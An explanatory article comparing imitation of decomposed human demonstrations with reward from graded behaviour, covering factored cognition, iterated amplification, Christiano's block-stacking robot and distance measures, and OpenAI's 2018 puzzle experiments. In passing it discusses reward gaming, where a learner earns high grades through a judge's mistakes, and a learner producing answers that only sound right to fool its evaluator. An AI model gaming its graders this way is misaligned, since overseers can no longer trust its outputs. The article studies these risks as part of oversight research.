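# Imitating decomposed demonstrations or training on reward for graded behaviour

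## Two ways to train on a task broken into steps

Splitting a large task into smaller ones can help train an AI system to perform it in two ways. In the first, someone carries out the small steps and the system learns to copy the work. In the second, the system makes its own attempts, several people divide the work of judging them, and training favours the attempts that earn good grades. Ought, a non-profit research group that studied how to divide up reasoning, illustrated the difference in 2019 with a grammar exercise. In one version, a participant receives a sentence and the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and returns a list. In the other, the participant sees two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one.

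Listing the nouns in a single sentence leaves little work to divide. For a whole book, though, each worker could list the nouns on one page while somebody else merged the lists, or each judge could check one page of a finished list against the text. Both arrangements are factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as solving hard problems by combining small contributions from people who do not know the big picture. The first is factored generation, which produces the answer to a task. The second is factored evaluation, which judges answers someone else has produced.

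In 2019, Ought moved its experiments from generation to evaluation. One of its reasons was that demonstrations alone are an incomplete training signal for a learner that cannot copy them exactly. This argument depends on how copying and grading each affect a model.

### What copying and grading do to a model

A model that answers questions outputs a probability distribution, which assigns every possible answer a number between zero and one, with the numbers adding up to one. Given "The dog chased the cat", a half-trained model might put 0.4 on the list "dog, cat", 0.3 on "dog" alone, 0.1 on "chased", and 0.2 on all other answers combined. The system then draws an answer at random according to these probabilities. Language models draw one word or word-fragment at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. The distribution depends on the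 model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has billions of them. Training changes the parameters, which shifts the distribution.

Imitation learning needs a record of someone's behaviour. In its simplest form, supervised learning, the data are pairs of a question and the demonstrator's answer. For each pair, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the recorded answer, then moves the parameters in the direction that raises it. Because the probabilities add up to one, the total probability of the other answers falls, but the pair contains no information about which of them should fall the most.

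Reinforcement learning (RL) needs questions and a way of scoring answers, but no recorded answers. The learner samples an answer from its own distribution, and the training program adjusts the parameters according to the reward that answer earns. Over many samples, high-reward answers become more likely and low-reward answers less likely, as the researcher Rohin Shah explained in a comment on William_S's 2019 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. The learner has to find a good answer before a reward can reinforce it. William_S pointed out that a good set of human demonstrations lets the learner skip this exploration.

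If judges repeatedly say which of two answers is better, researchers can fit a scoring function to their choices and use its numerical output as the reward. Ought's second noun question, in which judges compare "dog" with "cat", is of this kind, so their choices can be used to train a model.

Either method needs a training signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of task by where that signal can come from. For some tasks, a program can compute it, for instance by scoring a game of Go. For others, a person can provide it by performing the task, such as labelling a picture, or by judging a machine's performance. Researchers turned to decomposition for the third kind, which no one person can perform or judge, such as designing a transit system or managing every detail of the security of a large computer network.

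### Iterated amplification

Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. With 15 minutes and a computer, you could answer some questions, but you could answer many more if you could also delegate up to 100 tasks in that time to copies of yourself who were as able and motivated as you and answered instantly. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. If each copy had 100 assistants of its own, the second level would add 10,000 workers, and you could keep adding levels.

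*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training procedure called iterated amplification, in which copies of the learner act as the assistants. For question-answering, it works as follows.

1. A person receives a question and, instead of answering it outright, asks a useful subquestion.
2. A copy of the current learner answers the subquestion. The person asks several more, and copies of the learner answer those too.
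3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The learner trains on the result, so that it comes to give such answers directly.
5. The process starts again with the improved learner supplying the subanswers.

At first the learner answers at random, so the person has no useful help and can answer only easy questions. The learner learns to answer these too. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones for the learner, which learns to answer the harder questions as well. At every stage, the person working with copies of the learner is somewhat more capable than the learner alone, and the learner keeps learning to match that combination. To save the person time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the answers.

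The procedure assumes that people can do two things, which OpenAI illustrates with network security. First, they can split a piece of the task into clear parts. For example, "defend a collection of servers and routers" becomes separate questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Second, they can do the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

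*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates the scheme with a hypothetical model that can add and has learned single-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten, and the algebraic rules for splitting a product. To compute 384 × 19, the system splits it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19. It then splits 300 × 19 into 300 × 10 and 300 × 9, and 84 × 19 into 80 × 19 and 4 × 19, continuing until it reaches products the model knows. Once the model can compute 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 in a single pass, the system only has to add 5,700 and 1,596 to get 7,296. The model is then trained to output 7,296 directly. Assembling the answer from parts is the amplification step, and training the model to produce it in one pass is the distillation step. Distillation matters because the full tree of subquestions can grow exponentially with the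 size of the problem, which makes it impractical to run each time.

In this example the model copies the collaboration's answer, but the collaboration can instead judge the model's answer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates the two variants, writing M for the model and Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to M. In imitative amplification, M trains to reproduce Amp(M)'s answers. In approval-based amplification, M answers first and trains to maximize Amp(M)'s approval.

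In the approval version, M proposes an answer to 384 × 19, say 7,295, and the human uses the copies to judge how good it is. The human can break this judgement into smaller questions, such as whether the last digit fits and whether the size is plausible. The last digit is wrong, because 4 × 9 is 36 and the product must end in 6. The size is plausible, because 400 × 20 is 8,000 and the true product must be a little lower. This is factored evaluation, whereas the imitative version uses factored generation within the same loop. Christiano and colleagues trained their learner on answers, but they suspected that in many important applications one would learn a reward function from the combined system and train the learner to maximize it.

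### When an exact copy is out of reach

The choice would matter less if distillation worked perfectly, but Evans and colleagues think that is unlikely in general. One reason is limited capacity, the range of behaviours that a model of a given size and design can represent and learn. In their example, a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single pass, even from correct answers, and no general method compresses an exponentially large tree of calls into one call.

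Suppose that such a network can assign a probability of at most 0.3 to 7,296, the correct answer to 384 × 19. Under one setting of the parameters, the remaining 0.7 goes to 7,295, and under another it goes to 1,296. Supervised learning scores both settings equally on this question because it uses only the probability of the recorded answer, which is 0.3 in each case. A shopkeeper pricing 384 items at 19 dollars each would prefer the first setting, since its mistake costs one dollar rather than six thousand. Somebody entering the product into a combination lock would have no preference, because neither wrong number would open it.

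So a demonstration identifies one good behaviour, while a reward ranks all behaviours. The demonstration is enough for a learner that can reach the demonstrated behaviour, but a learner that cannot also needs a ranking of the behaviours it can reach. In Ought's formulation, generation still needs a distance metric that can compare any behaviour of the learner with the demonstration. (This need not be a metric in the mathematical sense, because the distance may change when the two behaviours change places.) The shopkeeper and the person at the lock would want different distance measures, and the learner cannot tell from the number 7,296 which of them it is working for.

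Robotics researchers call the same difficulty misspecification. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap between an expert and its imitator to three kinds of error. The first comes from a poor search for good parameters, which more computation can improve, and the second from having too few demonstrations, which more data can fix. The third, misspecification error, arises when the learner cannot carry out the expert's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation), and neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. For example, a self-driving car may be unable to read the hand gestures that a human driver reads at a junction. A humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get there, in which case practising the expert's second half is wasted effort. They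 argue that because such a learner must make some mistakes, it has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. The sensible target is then the best policy the learner can carry out.

Researchers have ranked the reachable policies in different ways. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses the probability that a policy departs from the expert's at any point before the end of a run. It computes this probability in two environments, keeps the larger value, and treats the policy with the smallest result as the best available. This distance measure is clear and usable but crude, because a harmless mistake on the last step counts as much as a disastrous one on the first.

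Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take another route, which starts from a set of candidate reward functions. For driving, the set might include functions that measure how well a car keeps to the centre of its lane and obeys the speed limit. Nobody knows which candidate is the true reward, so the learner prepares for the worst of them. Write J(π, r) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under the reward function r, and π<sub>E</sub> for the expert's policy. The learner looks for the policy that solves

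$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r}\ \big[\,J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r)\,\big],$$

that is, the policy whose shortfall against the expert is smallest under whichever candidate makes the shortfall largest. No person grades anything in this procedure. The ranking comes from the demonstrations together with the set of candidates, and if the set leaves out something that matters, the learner may give it up without penalty.

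Ought's argument therefore establishes that training needs something besides the demonstration, but this doesn't have to be a judge. It could be a distance measure or a well-chosen set of candidate rewards, if anyone could write one down. That may be feasible for a robot's joint angles. It is much harder to specify in advance what makes one flawed essay or piece of policy advice better than another, so a judge who can compare the two attempts is appealing for those tasks.

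Hubinger suggests that human approval should give a learner more information than a simple automatic distance, because people usually find it easier to evaluate behaviour than to produce it. He adds that a distance computed by a powerful language model could also be informative. Training on approval also risks reward gaming, in which the learner may find answers that aren't good but earn a high grade because of the judge's mistakes.

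### Two distinctions that are easy to run together

In copying, the standard is somebody's recorded behaviour, while in grading it is a judgement of what the learner itself did. The choice of algorithm does not determine which of the two a method uses. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a reward that the system infers from demonstrations, and their aim is still to match the expert. Hubinger describes a borderline case in which a human decides what they would have answered before seeing the model's answer, then rates how close the model came, so the grade measures success at copying.

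Whether to train by imitation or reward is a separate choice from whether to supervise the steps of the work or only the final result. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) calls the latter two options supervising process and supervising outcomes. Its example is a question-answering system with parts that turn a question into web searches, extract relevant passages from the results, and shorten long answers. Supervising the process means training each part separately on "human demonstrations or feedback". For instance, people can demonstrate a good search query for the model to copy, or they can rate the queries it produces. They can also demonstrate or rate final results, so there are four combinations.

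| | Copying | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| **Each step** | The model learns to reproduce a person's search queries, extracts and summaries | A judge rates each query, extract and summary separately |
| **Final result only** | The model learns to reproduce a recorded final answer | A judge rates the final answer, and the model learns whatever searches lead to high ratings |

Ought gives two reasons for supervising steps: many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades, don't produce outcomes in time to learn from them, and a capable system will eventually game whatever outcome measure it trains on. It also concedes that training the whole system on the final result can almost always improve it by any single metric, which is the main attraction of that approach. Neither the reasons nor the concession favours imitating demonstrations over rewarding graded behaviour, or the reverse.

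Iterated amplification with imitation belongs in two cells of the table. The model that predicts the person's subquestions copies individual steps. The learner is trained only on questions and finished answers, so it copies final results, and its method does not have to resemble the decomposition that produced them.

Factored evaluation can also cause confusion, because it divides the judging into steps, while the output being judged may have no visible steps. A judge can check the list "dog, cat" by asking whether each word is a noun and whether the sentence contains any other nouns, even if the model produced the list in one go. In other cases, the steps in the judging match the steps in the output. For an experiment on arguments about film reviews, Ought had experts lay out a claim, the subclaims that support it and quotations that support those, and showed each judge only one link of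 the argument. If the judges thought any link was invalid, the whole claim counted as false.

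## The block-stacking robot: what an imperfect imitator should copy

Paul Christiano, the first author of the paper that introduced iterated amplification, discusses learners that cannot copy their teachers exactly in *Against mimicry*, an undated essay from his blog on AI control. In his example, a robot learns to stack blocks by imitating a person who is quick and usually succeeds. The robot can also stack the blocks, but only slowly, and by several standard measures of similarity it imitates the person best when it lets the pile collapse every time.

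### The case for copying

Christiano thinks copying is a more sensible approach to AI safety than it first appears. His "copycat" is an AI system that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. This rules out most possible catastrophes, for a reason that is easy to understand.

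Christiano answers the objection that a person is never in a machine's situation by proposing remote control. The user operates the machine through the same controls that the AI would use, so the AI can copy the user's actions. If the user sees things that the machine's sensors miss, the system predicts what the user would do from the readings it has.

Another objection is that people are bad at many of the tasks we want machines to do, such as moving a robot arm smoothly. For these tasks, Christiano would have the AI imitate a person who has help from another AI. One system could handle the basic motions while the person combines them into a complex task, and a second system could learn to copy the whole sequence. This is the idea behind iterated amplification. An imitator can also use ordinary problem-solving techniques, such as running a planning algorithm to predict which plan a person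 would follow.

All of these answers leave open whether the copy will be exact. Christiano thinks most realistic systems will fail to mimic human performance exactly in any rich domain, because a machine may be superhuman in many respects and still unable to match people in others.

### Which robot is closest to the person?

In the essay's example, the person stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but its failures are nearly indistinguishable from the person's.

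The robot fails in a fraction f of trials, and we assume for simplicity that its failures look exactly like the person's. The person produces a fast stack with probability 0.95 and a collapse with probability 0.05. The robot produces a slow stack with probability 1 − f and a collapse with probability f. It could learn any f from 0 to 1, and anyone who wanted stacked blocks would choose 0.

Christiano says that under many natural definitions, the "best" imitation has f = 1 instead. He doesn't give the arithmetic, but here it is for the simplest definition, the chance that the person and the robot do the same thing when each makes one attempt. A collapse is the only outcome they share, so this chance is 0.05 × f. It is zero if the robot always succeeds and highest, at 5%, if the robot always fails.

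Another common measure is the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is infinite whenever P gives some probability to an outcome that has no probability under Q. Let P be the robot's distribution and Q the person's. The person never stacks slowly, so the divergence is infinite for every f below 1. At f = 1 it is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). By this measure, a robot that manages a slow stack once in a thousand attempts is infinitely far from the person, and a robot that never manages one is 3 nats away.

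If the two distributions are swapped, the divergence is infinite for every f, because the person often stacks quickly and the robot never does. Supervised learning minimizes this swapped divergence when it raises the probability of the recorded demonstrations. Taken literally, it gives no reason to choose one value of f over another.

In practice, though, a trained model rarely gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of stacking quickly, whatever else it learns. The divergence is then about 13.1 nats if the robot fails 5% of the time, and about 12.9 if it fails nearly always. Training can't make the fast stacks more probable, so it can reduce the divergence only by making the failures more probable.

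The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinities. It is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to an equal mixture of the two. In this example it falls steadily as f rises, from 0.693 at f = 0 (its largest possible value, ln 2) to about 0.593 at f = 1.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 1 at f = 0, falls to 0.95 at f = 0.05, and stays at 0.95 for any higher failure rate.

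| Measure | f = 0 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the person (higher is closer) | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| KL(robot ‖ person) | infinite | infinite | infinite | 3.0 |
| KL(person ‖ robot) | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 0.658 | 0.609 | 0.593 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Total variation complicates Christiano's claim that constant failure makes the robot as hard as possible to distinguish from the person. Suppose a judge watches a single attempt, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, and has to say whose it was. The judge's best possible success rate is (1 + total variation)/2, which is 97.5% for every f from 0.05 up. A robot that fails one time in twenty is therefore as hard to identify as one that always fails.

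The claim does hold if the judge states a probability instead of making one best guess, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right player. The judge's smallest possible average loss is then ln 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This loss is highest at f = 1, so the judge is most uncertain there.

Under both scoring rules, the robot that always succeeds is the easiest to identify, because it never does anything the person does. This is also why the copycat's guarantee no longer holds. A robot that always fails satisfies the guarantee, since every one of its attempts is something the person sometimes does, while a robot that carefully stacks the blocks in ten seconds violates it. Christiano concludes that an inexact imitator comes with no such guarantee, and that we wouldn't want this one anyway. What the robot does will depend on how it approximates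 an objective it cannot meet.

### Can a better distance fix it?

All the measures in the table treat two outcomes as either the same or different, so they count a slow stack as no closer to a fast stack than a heap of fallen blocks is. In a 2019 forum discussion of the essay, one participant suggested using the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how similar the outcomes are.

If each distribution is pictured as piles of earth, one for each outcome, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to rearrange the person's piles into the robot's. Work here means the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels, so someone first has to specify how far apart the outcomes are.

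Suppose a slow stack is 1 unit from a fast stack, and a collapse is 10 units from either. If the robot always fails, 0.95 of the earth travels 10 units, so the Wasserstein distance is 9.5. If the robot fails 5% of the time, the person's collapses stay where they are and 0.95 of the earth travels 1 unit, so the distance is 0.95. If the robot never fails, 0.95 still travels 1 unit, but the other 0.05 travels 10 units from "collapse" to "slow stack", for a total of 1.45.

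The distance is smallest at f = 0.05, as long as a slow stack counts as closer to a fast one than a collapse does. This is a large improvement on a robot that always fails. But the robot is now supposed to drop the blocks in one trial out of twenty because the person does, even though it could stack them every time.

The result also depends on the distances between outcomes. Suppose we measure those in seconds, and a collapse takes 2 seconds. A fast stack is 1 second from a collapse and 7 seconds from a slow stack. A robot that always fails has a Wasserstein distance of 0.95 from the person, against 6.65 for one that fails 5% of the time, so the best imitation is again to fail every time. Although nobody would choose to judge block-stacking by time alone, comparing two recordings frame by frame could have a similar effect, since a slow stack is out of step with a fast one almost from the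 start.

A reward of one point per completed stack avoids these difficulties because it doesn't compare the robot with the person. The robot's expected reward is 1 − f, which is highest at f = 0. Someone has to decide that completed stacks matter and speed doesn't, whether they are choosing this reward or the distances between outcomes, but the reward makes that decision more explicit.

This decision is easy for blocks but not for written answers. Suppose the demonstrator writes "The last train leaves at 11:40 pm." One imperfect copy has 11:50 and another has 11:30. A third reads "You can still get a train home until twenty to midnight." If we count changed characters, the two wrong answers are equally close to the demonstration and the correct one is much further away. A measure of meaning might put the correct answer first, but we would still need to rank the other two. Both are wrong by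 ten minutes, but a traveller who believes 11:30 only waits ten minutes, while one who believes 11:50 misses the train.

We could build that asymmetry into a distance for train times. A general question-answering system also gets questions about leases and chest infections, where different mistakes are costly, and somebody who chose a suitable distance afresh for each question would in effect be grading the answers. The participant who proposed the Wasserstein distance wondered whether this was the real problem, that for things like text answers "there's no great metric". Another was pretty sure that it was. (Some later experiments on mathematics problems do use similarity to a model solution as the reward.)

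### Will the learner always fall short?

The same participant also asked what stops the robot from copying the person. If the robot's arm is slow, remote control seems to solve the problem, because a person operating that arm would be slow too, and the robot could copy what it saw. Another possibility is that the robot's model is too small to represent the person's behaviour, but the participant would be somewhat surprised if this were a big issue.

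Another participant replied that a robot can fail to learn the right policy for many reasons, even when its body could carry it out. Its model may indeed be too small, or it may have had too little data. Training may have got stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters helps but a very different setting would be better. Or the robot may have learned from recordings of robots at play, which contain nothing like the person's way of doing the task.

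The reply conceded that not all of these would produce a robot that can copy only the failures. But some differences between person and robot will probably remain even under remote control. In that case, the reply argued, imitating factored cognition gives the learner the wrong incentives, while optimizing for factored evaluation gives it the right ones. Its writer also expected AI to be capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk before it can imitate a human exactly, so waiting for perfect imitators would not help.

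Christiano's own case rests mainly on limited capacity, which neither more data nor a better search can fix. In the same discussion, he said he wrote the essay mostly with amplified agents in mind, meaning people who work with copies of the learner, as in iterated amplification.

Training the learner also improves the copies that assist the person, so the amplified agent becomes harder to imitate. Eventually the combined system will do something that a single pass through the learner cannot reproduce. Wei Dai, another participant, agreed that continued amplification will definitely reach a point where the learner cannot imitate its target. A larger model would only postpone this, because the amplified system contains many copies of whatever model one builds.

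An inexact copy may lose the good qualities of the original. Another forum comment describes a robot arm that picks up a glass. If the arm follows the demonstrated movement only approximately, it may close its fingers beside the glass and miss it. The comment adds that copying can be harder than doing the task, especially for a model that produces its output piece by piece. For instance, it is easy to write down a large number and its factors if you choose the factors first and multiply them. But a model that imitates a page where the number comes first has to write the number and then factor it.

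The capacity argument doesn't imply that a graded learner would do better at the hardest tasks, since its model is just as small. A grader can still steer it towards the mistakes that matter least. Experiments have to show how soon a real learner runs out of capacity, and researchers have since measured such gaps between small language models and their stronger teachers.

### Learning the distance from demonstrations

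If nobody can write down the right distance, a program might be able to learn it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour and then trains a learner on that reward. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano explains an algorithm of this kind that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. He calls the human expert Hugh, the learner Arthur, and the evaluator Eva. Arthur and Eva are both AI systems, and Eva tries to tell Arthur's behaviour from Hugh's. The algorithm repeats two steps.

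1. Eva finds a rule that separates Hugh's behaviour from every strategy Arthur has produced so far.
2. Arthur uses reinforcement learning to find a new strategy that the rule classifies as Hugh's.

Eva has to consider all of Arthur's past strategies, because if it responded only to the latest one, the two could cycle indefinitely. Abbeel and Ng call Eva's rule a reward function but stress that it need not be the reward anyone cares about. The rule is linear: it gives a weight to each item on a list of measurable features that people have to supply, such as the score in a game, and adds up the results.

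Suppose the only feature in the block example is whether the stack was completed. If Arthur completes every stack, Eva can tell him from Hugh because Hugh fails more often. Arthur then has to fail more often to pass as Hugh, and the process settles at f = 0.05. Christiano notes that the algorithm will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that a linear rule can detect, including the 5% failure rate in this example.

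The worst-case method of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, in which people choose a set of candidate rewards, can do better here. If the only candidate is a point for each completed stack, the robot's shortfall against the person is 0.95 − (1 − f), or f − 0.05. This is lowest at f = 0, so the robot may surpass the person. But suppose a cautious designer adds a second candidate that deducts a point for every second used, and that a collapse again takes 2 seconds. The person averages 2.95 seconds and the robot 10 − 8f, so the robot's shortfall on speed is 7.05 − 8f. The larger of the two shortfalls is smallest where they are equal, at f ≈ 0.79. A robot that could stack the blocks every time would then knock them over in nearly four trials out of five, because the second candidate deducts as much for a second of delay as the first awards for a completed stack.

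Adversarial imitation doesn't need a list of features. Eva can be a neural network that uses any detail of the behaviour, and Arthur is trained to fool it. Christiano traces this approach to the generative adversarial models of Goodfellow, Bengio and others, in which one network produces imitations and a second tries to tell them from real data. Eva can pick up regularities that nobody thought to write down, but it also uses differences that nobody cares about. If Eva outputs probabilities and is trained with log loss, then training Arthur against a perfect Eva minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which again gives f = 1 for the block-stacking robot.

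People can build their judgement of what matters into inverse reinforcement learning through the features or the candidate rewards. In adversarial imitation, that judgement enters only through the demonstrations, along with anything else that happens to distinguish the demonstrator.

In Christiano's example, this goes wrong even though the right feature is on the list. The human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot learn to do. Eva may settle on the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A learner that trains to collect stars may then end up with very few points, although it could have scored as high as the human. Abbeel and Ng exclude such cases by assuming that the learner can optimize any linear reward as well as the human can, which is not true of this learner or the block-stacking robot.

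### Changing the demonstration instead

Christiano proposes asking the human to play differently and leaving the learner unchanged. If Eva is looking out for stars, Hugh stops collecting them, looks for another way to score well, and lets Eva learn a new rule. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a general training procedure.

In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva tries to tell whose attempt is whose. Hugh must always accomplish the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass for Hugh. The rounds continue until Eva can't tell the players apart, Hugh can't succeed while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh.

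With blocks, Eva would soon notice that Hugh takes 3 seconds and Arthur takes 10. Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds and discard any attempt in which the pile collapsed. Now Arthur can copy him exactly, by stacking the blocks slowly every time. At f = 0 every distance in the table would be zero, so it no longer matters which one we choose. (If Hugh slowed down but left his failures in, Arthur would learn to fail 5% of the time.)

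The procedure depends on Eva's ability to recognize success. Hugh always succeeds, so if Arthur fails and Eva can tell, she can also tell which of them is Arthur. Once she can no longer tell them apart, Arthur must be succeeding too. Nobody has to define success formally, which makes the procedure attractive for tasks such as writing a clear explanatory document. But if Eva can't tell a sound explanation from one that merely sounds right, the game can end with Arthur producing the latter.

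This way of learning limits Arthur to what Christiano calls the intersection of Hugh's abilities and Arthur's. He defines the intersection as unable to do a task if Eva can divide all the ways of accomplishing it into a set H and a set A, where Hugh cannot learn any method in A and Arthur cannot learn any method in H. Training would then fail because Eva could always tell Hugh and Arthur apart. If no such division exists, the intersection can do the task.

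The behaviours that Hugh and Arthur share may achieve much less than either could alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but neither can do it the other's way. Arthur therefore never learns to cross the room by imitating Hugh, though it could learn to crawl across if it were rewarded for reaching the other side.

In exchange, this approach keeps much of the copycat's appeal. Neither AI system is trying to change the outside world, because only Hugh is trying to accomplish the task. Hugh is very unlikely to do something catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it will attribute the action to Arthur, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid it. People can also refuse to carry out any action that Eva thinks is probably Arthur's.

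Hugh has to understand what Eva has learned in order to avoid whatever gives him away, so Eva must be transparent, explain its judgements, or give him feedback detailed enough for him to learn by trial and error. If Eva uses a linear rule, he might just read the weights. In harder cases he may need AI assistants. For example, a player whose natural movements look too human could steer a character with instructions like "move to point X" and let software choose the path. Experience with adversarial models also suggests that Eva and Arthur must stay roughly equal in strength.

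Playing a full round for every decision would take too much work. Christiano therefore proposes that Arthur usually act alone, and that people start a round only now and then, at random or when another system flags a possible mistake. Hugh then chooses his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva sees both and guesses which is Arthur's. If she is right, she gains a point and Arthur loses one, and the reverse happens if she is wrong. Arthur chooses every action as if such a round were going to happen.

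Hugh would need help from trained systems, as in iterated amplification, to get beyond the intersection. Christiano is less certain how often that would work. In *Imitation and justification* he suggests making the demonstrations more informative. A person who plays Go for the system to copy would explain each move, such as by pointing out which groups of stones are dead. The system learns to produce moves with explanations and discards the explanations when it plays. The explanations would also help the evaluator, which could give a low score to any complicated action that serves no purpose a human would claim. Christiano is still unsure whether these explanations will be enough, since imitating a person may remain harder than solving the problem.

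Wei Dai made a simpler suggestion for iterated amplification in correspondence with Christiano and others. An amplified overseer could simplify what it teaches, as an adult does for a child. It would raise the difficulty gradually, back off when the model stopped learning well, and then try another way of improving performance that the model might follow. For multiplication, the overseer might write out the partial sums instead of demonstrating products in one step. Wei Dai reported that he got no reply on this point.

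His proposal needs no Eva, but the overseer still has to decide whether the model is learning well, which requires measuring how close its copies are. Exact agreement is enough if the overseer teaches only what the model can reproduce exactly. But the overseer must then leave out everything harder, including tasks where a nearly correct answer would have been useful.

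## Five algorithmic puzzles learned by imitation

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran the first experiments with iterated amplification, using five puzzles with exact answers. The method's training loop closely resembles that of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. But AlphaZero had an external objective, winning, while here only the expert's way of splitting questions and combining the answers defined the task. OpenAI used a hand-coded program as the expert to avoid the complications of working with people in a first prototype. The learner, a neural network, mastered all five puzzles by imitation, almost as quickly as when it trained on the correct answers.

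### Sixty-four moves from two lots of thirty-two

One of the puzzles concerns a permutation of 64 items. Imagine 64 numbered seats, each with a card naming the seat to take next, where no two cards name the same seat. The question is where someone who starts in seat x will be after k moves. If σ(x) is the seat after one move and σ<sup>k</sup>(x) the seat after k moves, the expert splits the question by the rules

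$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big),\qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma\big(\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))\big).$$

To find the seat after 64 moves, the expert asks the learner where 32 moves from x lead. If the learner replies "seat 17", the expert asks where 32 moves from seat 17 lead and gives the reply as its own answer. A question about 32 moves splits into two about 16, and so on down to two moves, for which the expert simply reads two cards. It can read any card at any time, and always correctly. (The questions in the experiment actually stopped at 63 moves, which the expert splits into 31, another 31, and one card.)

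This halving doesn't reduce the work if it is carried out in full, since 64 moves still require reading 64 cards. Halving helps only when the learner can answer a 32-move question in a single pass, because the expert then needs just two questions.

### Four processes at once

Training ran four processes in parallel.

1. The program draws a question, and the expert answers it with the learner's help. The program records the expert's subquestions, the learner's subanswers and the final answer.
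2. A second network, the predictor, trains on these records to predict what the expert will ask next and how it will answer.
3. The predictor takes the expert's place and answers many more questions with the help of copies of the learner. The program saves each question with its final answer.
4. The learner trains on the saved pairs by supervised learning.

The predictor has an easier job than the learner because it never sees all the cards and, for this puzzle, only has to learn the halving rule. But the learner's subanswers start as nonsense and change as the learner improves, so the predictor needs new records throughout training. If the subanswers contradict one another or don't lead to an answer, the expert answers with a question mark.

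Puzzle size started at 8 and rose to 64 during training. It increased whenever the learner matched at least 85% of the saved answers, not counting the question marks. The learner could therefore move on to harder puzzles without anyone checking its answers against the true ones.

For a 63-move question, the learner's training pair contains only the starting seat, the number 63 and the finishing seat, so the learner can find its own method. For instance, it might detect that the starting seat belongs to a closed loop of five seats, so 63 moves end in the same place as three. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

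### The other puzzles and the cost of learning them

| Puzzle | What the learner sees | Question | How the expert splits it | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation of 64 items | Where does x end up after k moves? | Half of the moves, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | A function f and 64 definitions, such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Find y, find z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
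| Wildcard search | A function that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six bits | What do the values add up to over all strings that match `0**1**`? | Put 0 for the first star, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How far is it from s to t? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | 64 points in separate trees, with one labelled point in each | Which label belongs to x's tree? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask the same question from there | 20,000 |

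In the shortest-path puzzle, the expert also compares suggestions. To find the first point on the way, it asks the learner for a suggestion, then gets a second by asking again or picking a random neighbour of the starting point. If both suggestions are neighbours of the starting point, it asks the learner about distances and keeps the closer one. The expert for union find uses similar ideas. So even in this experiment on imitation, the learner copied some answers that the expert had chosen by comparison. The random picks also introduced answers the learner might not have produced itself. These two puzzles needed the most calls to the expert.

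Supervised learning on the correct answers took tens of millions of examples. In the amplification runs, the expert supplied only the 6,000 to 24,000 calls in the table, which Christiano and colleagues round to "tens of thousands". Amplification therefore required less work from the expert, but the learner still trained on an enormous number of answers, which the predictor and the copies of the learner produced. A run lasted between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, and by the end each batch held 50 puzzles with at least 64 questions each.

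Producing the answers roughly doubled the computation per question. Each answer took between 3 and 10 runs of the learner and the predictor, and the learner then trained on it about ten times, so making an answer took about as much computation as learning from it. A parallel worker made the answers during training, so the elapsed time stayed the same. The learner also needed modestly more training steps than it did with the correct answers. OpenAI counted this as a success because the aim was only to match supervised learning with less information.

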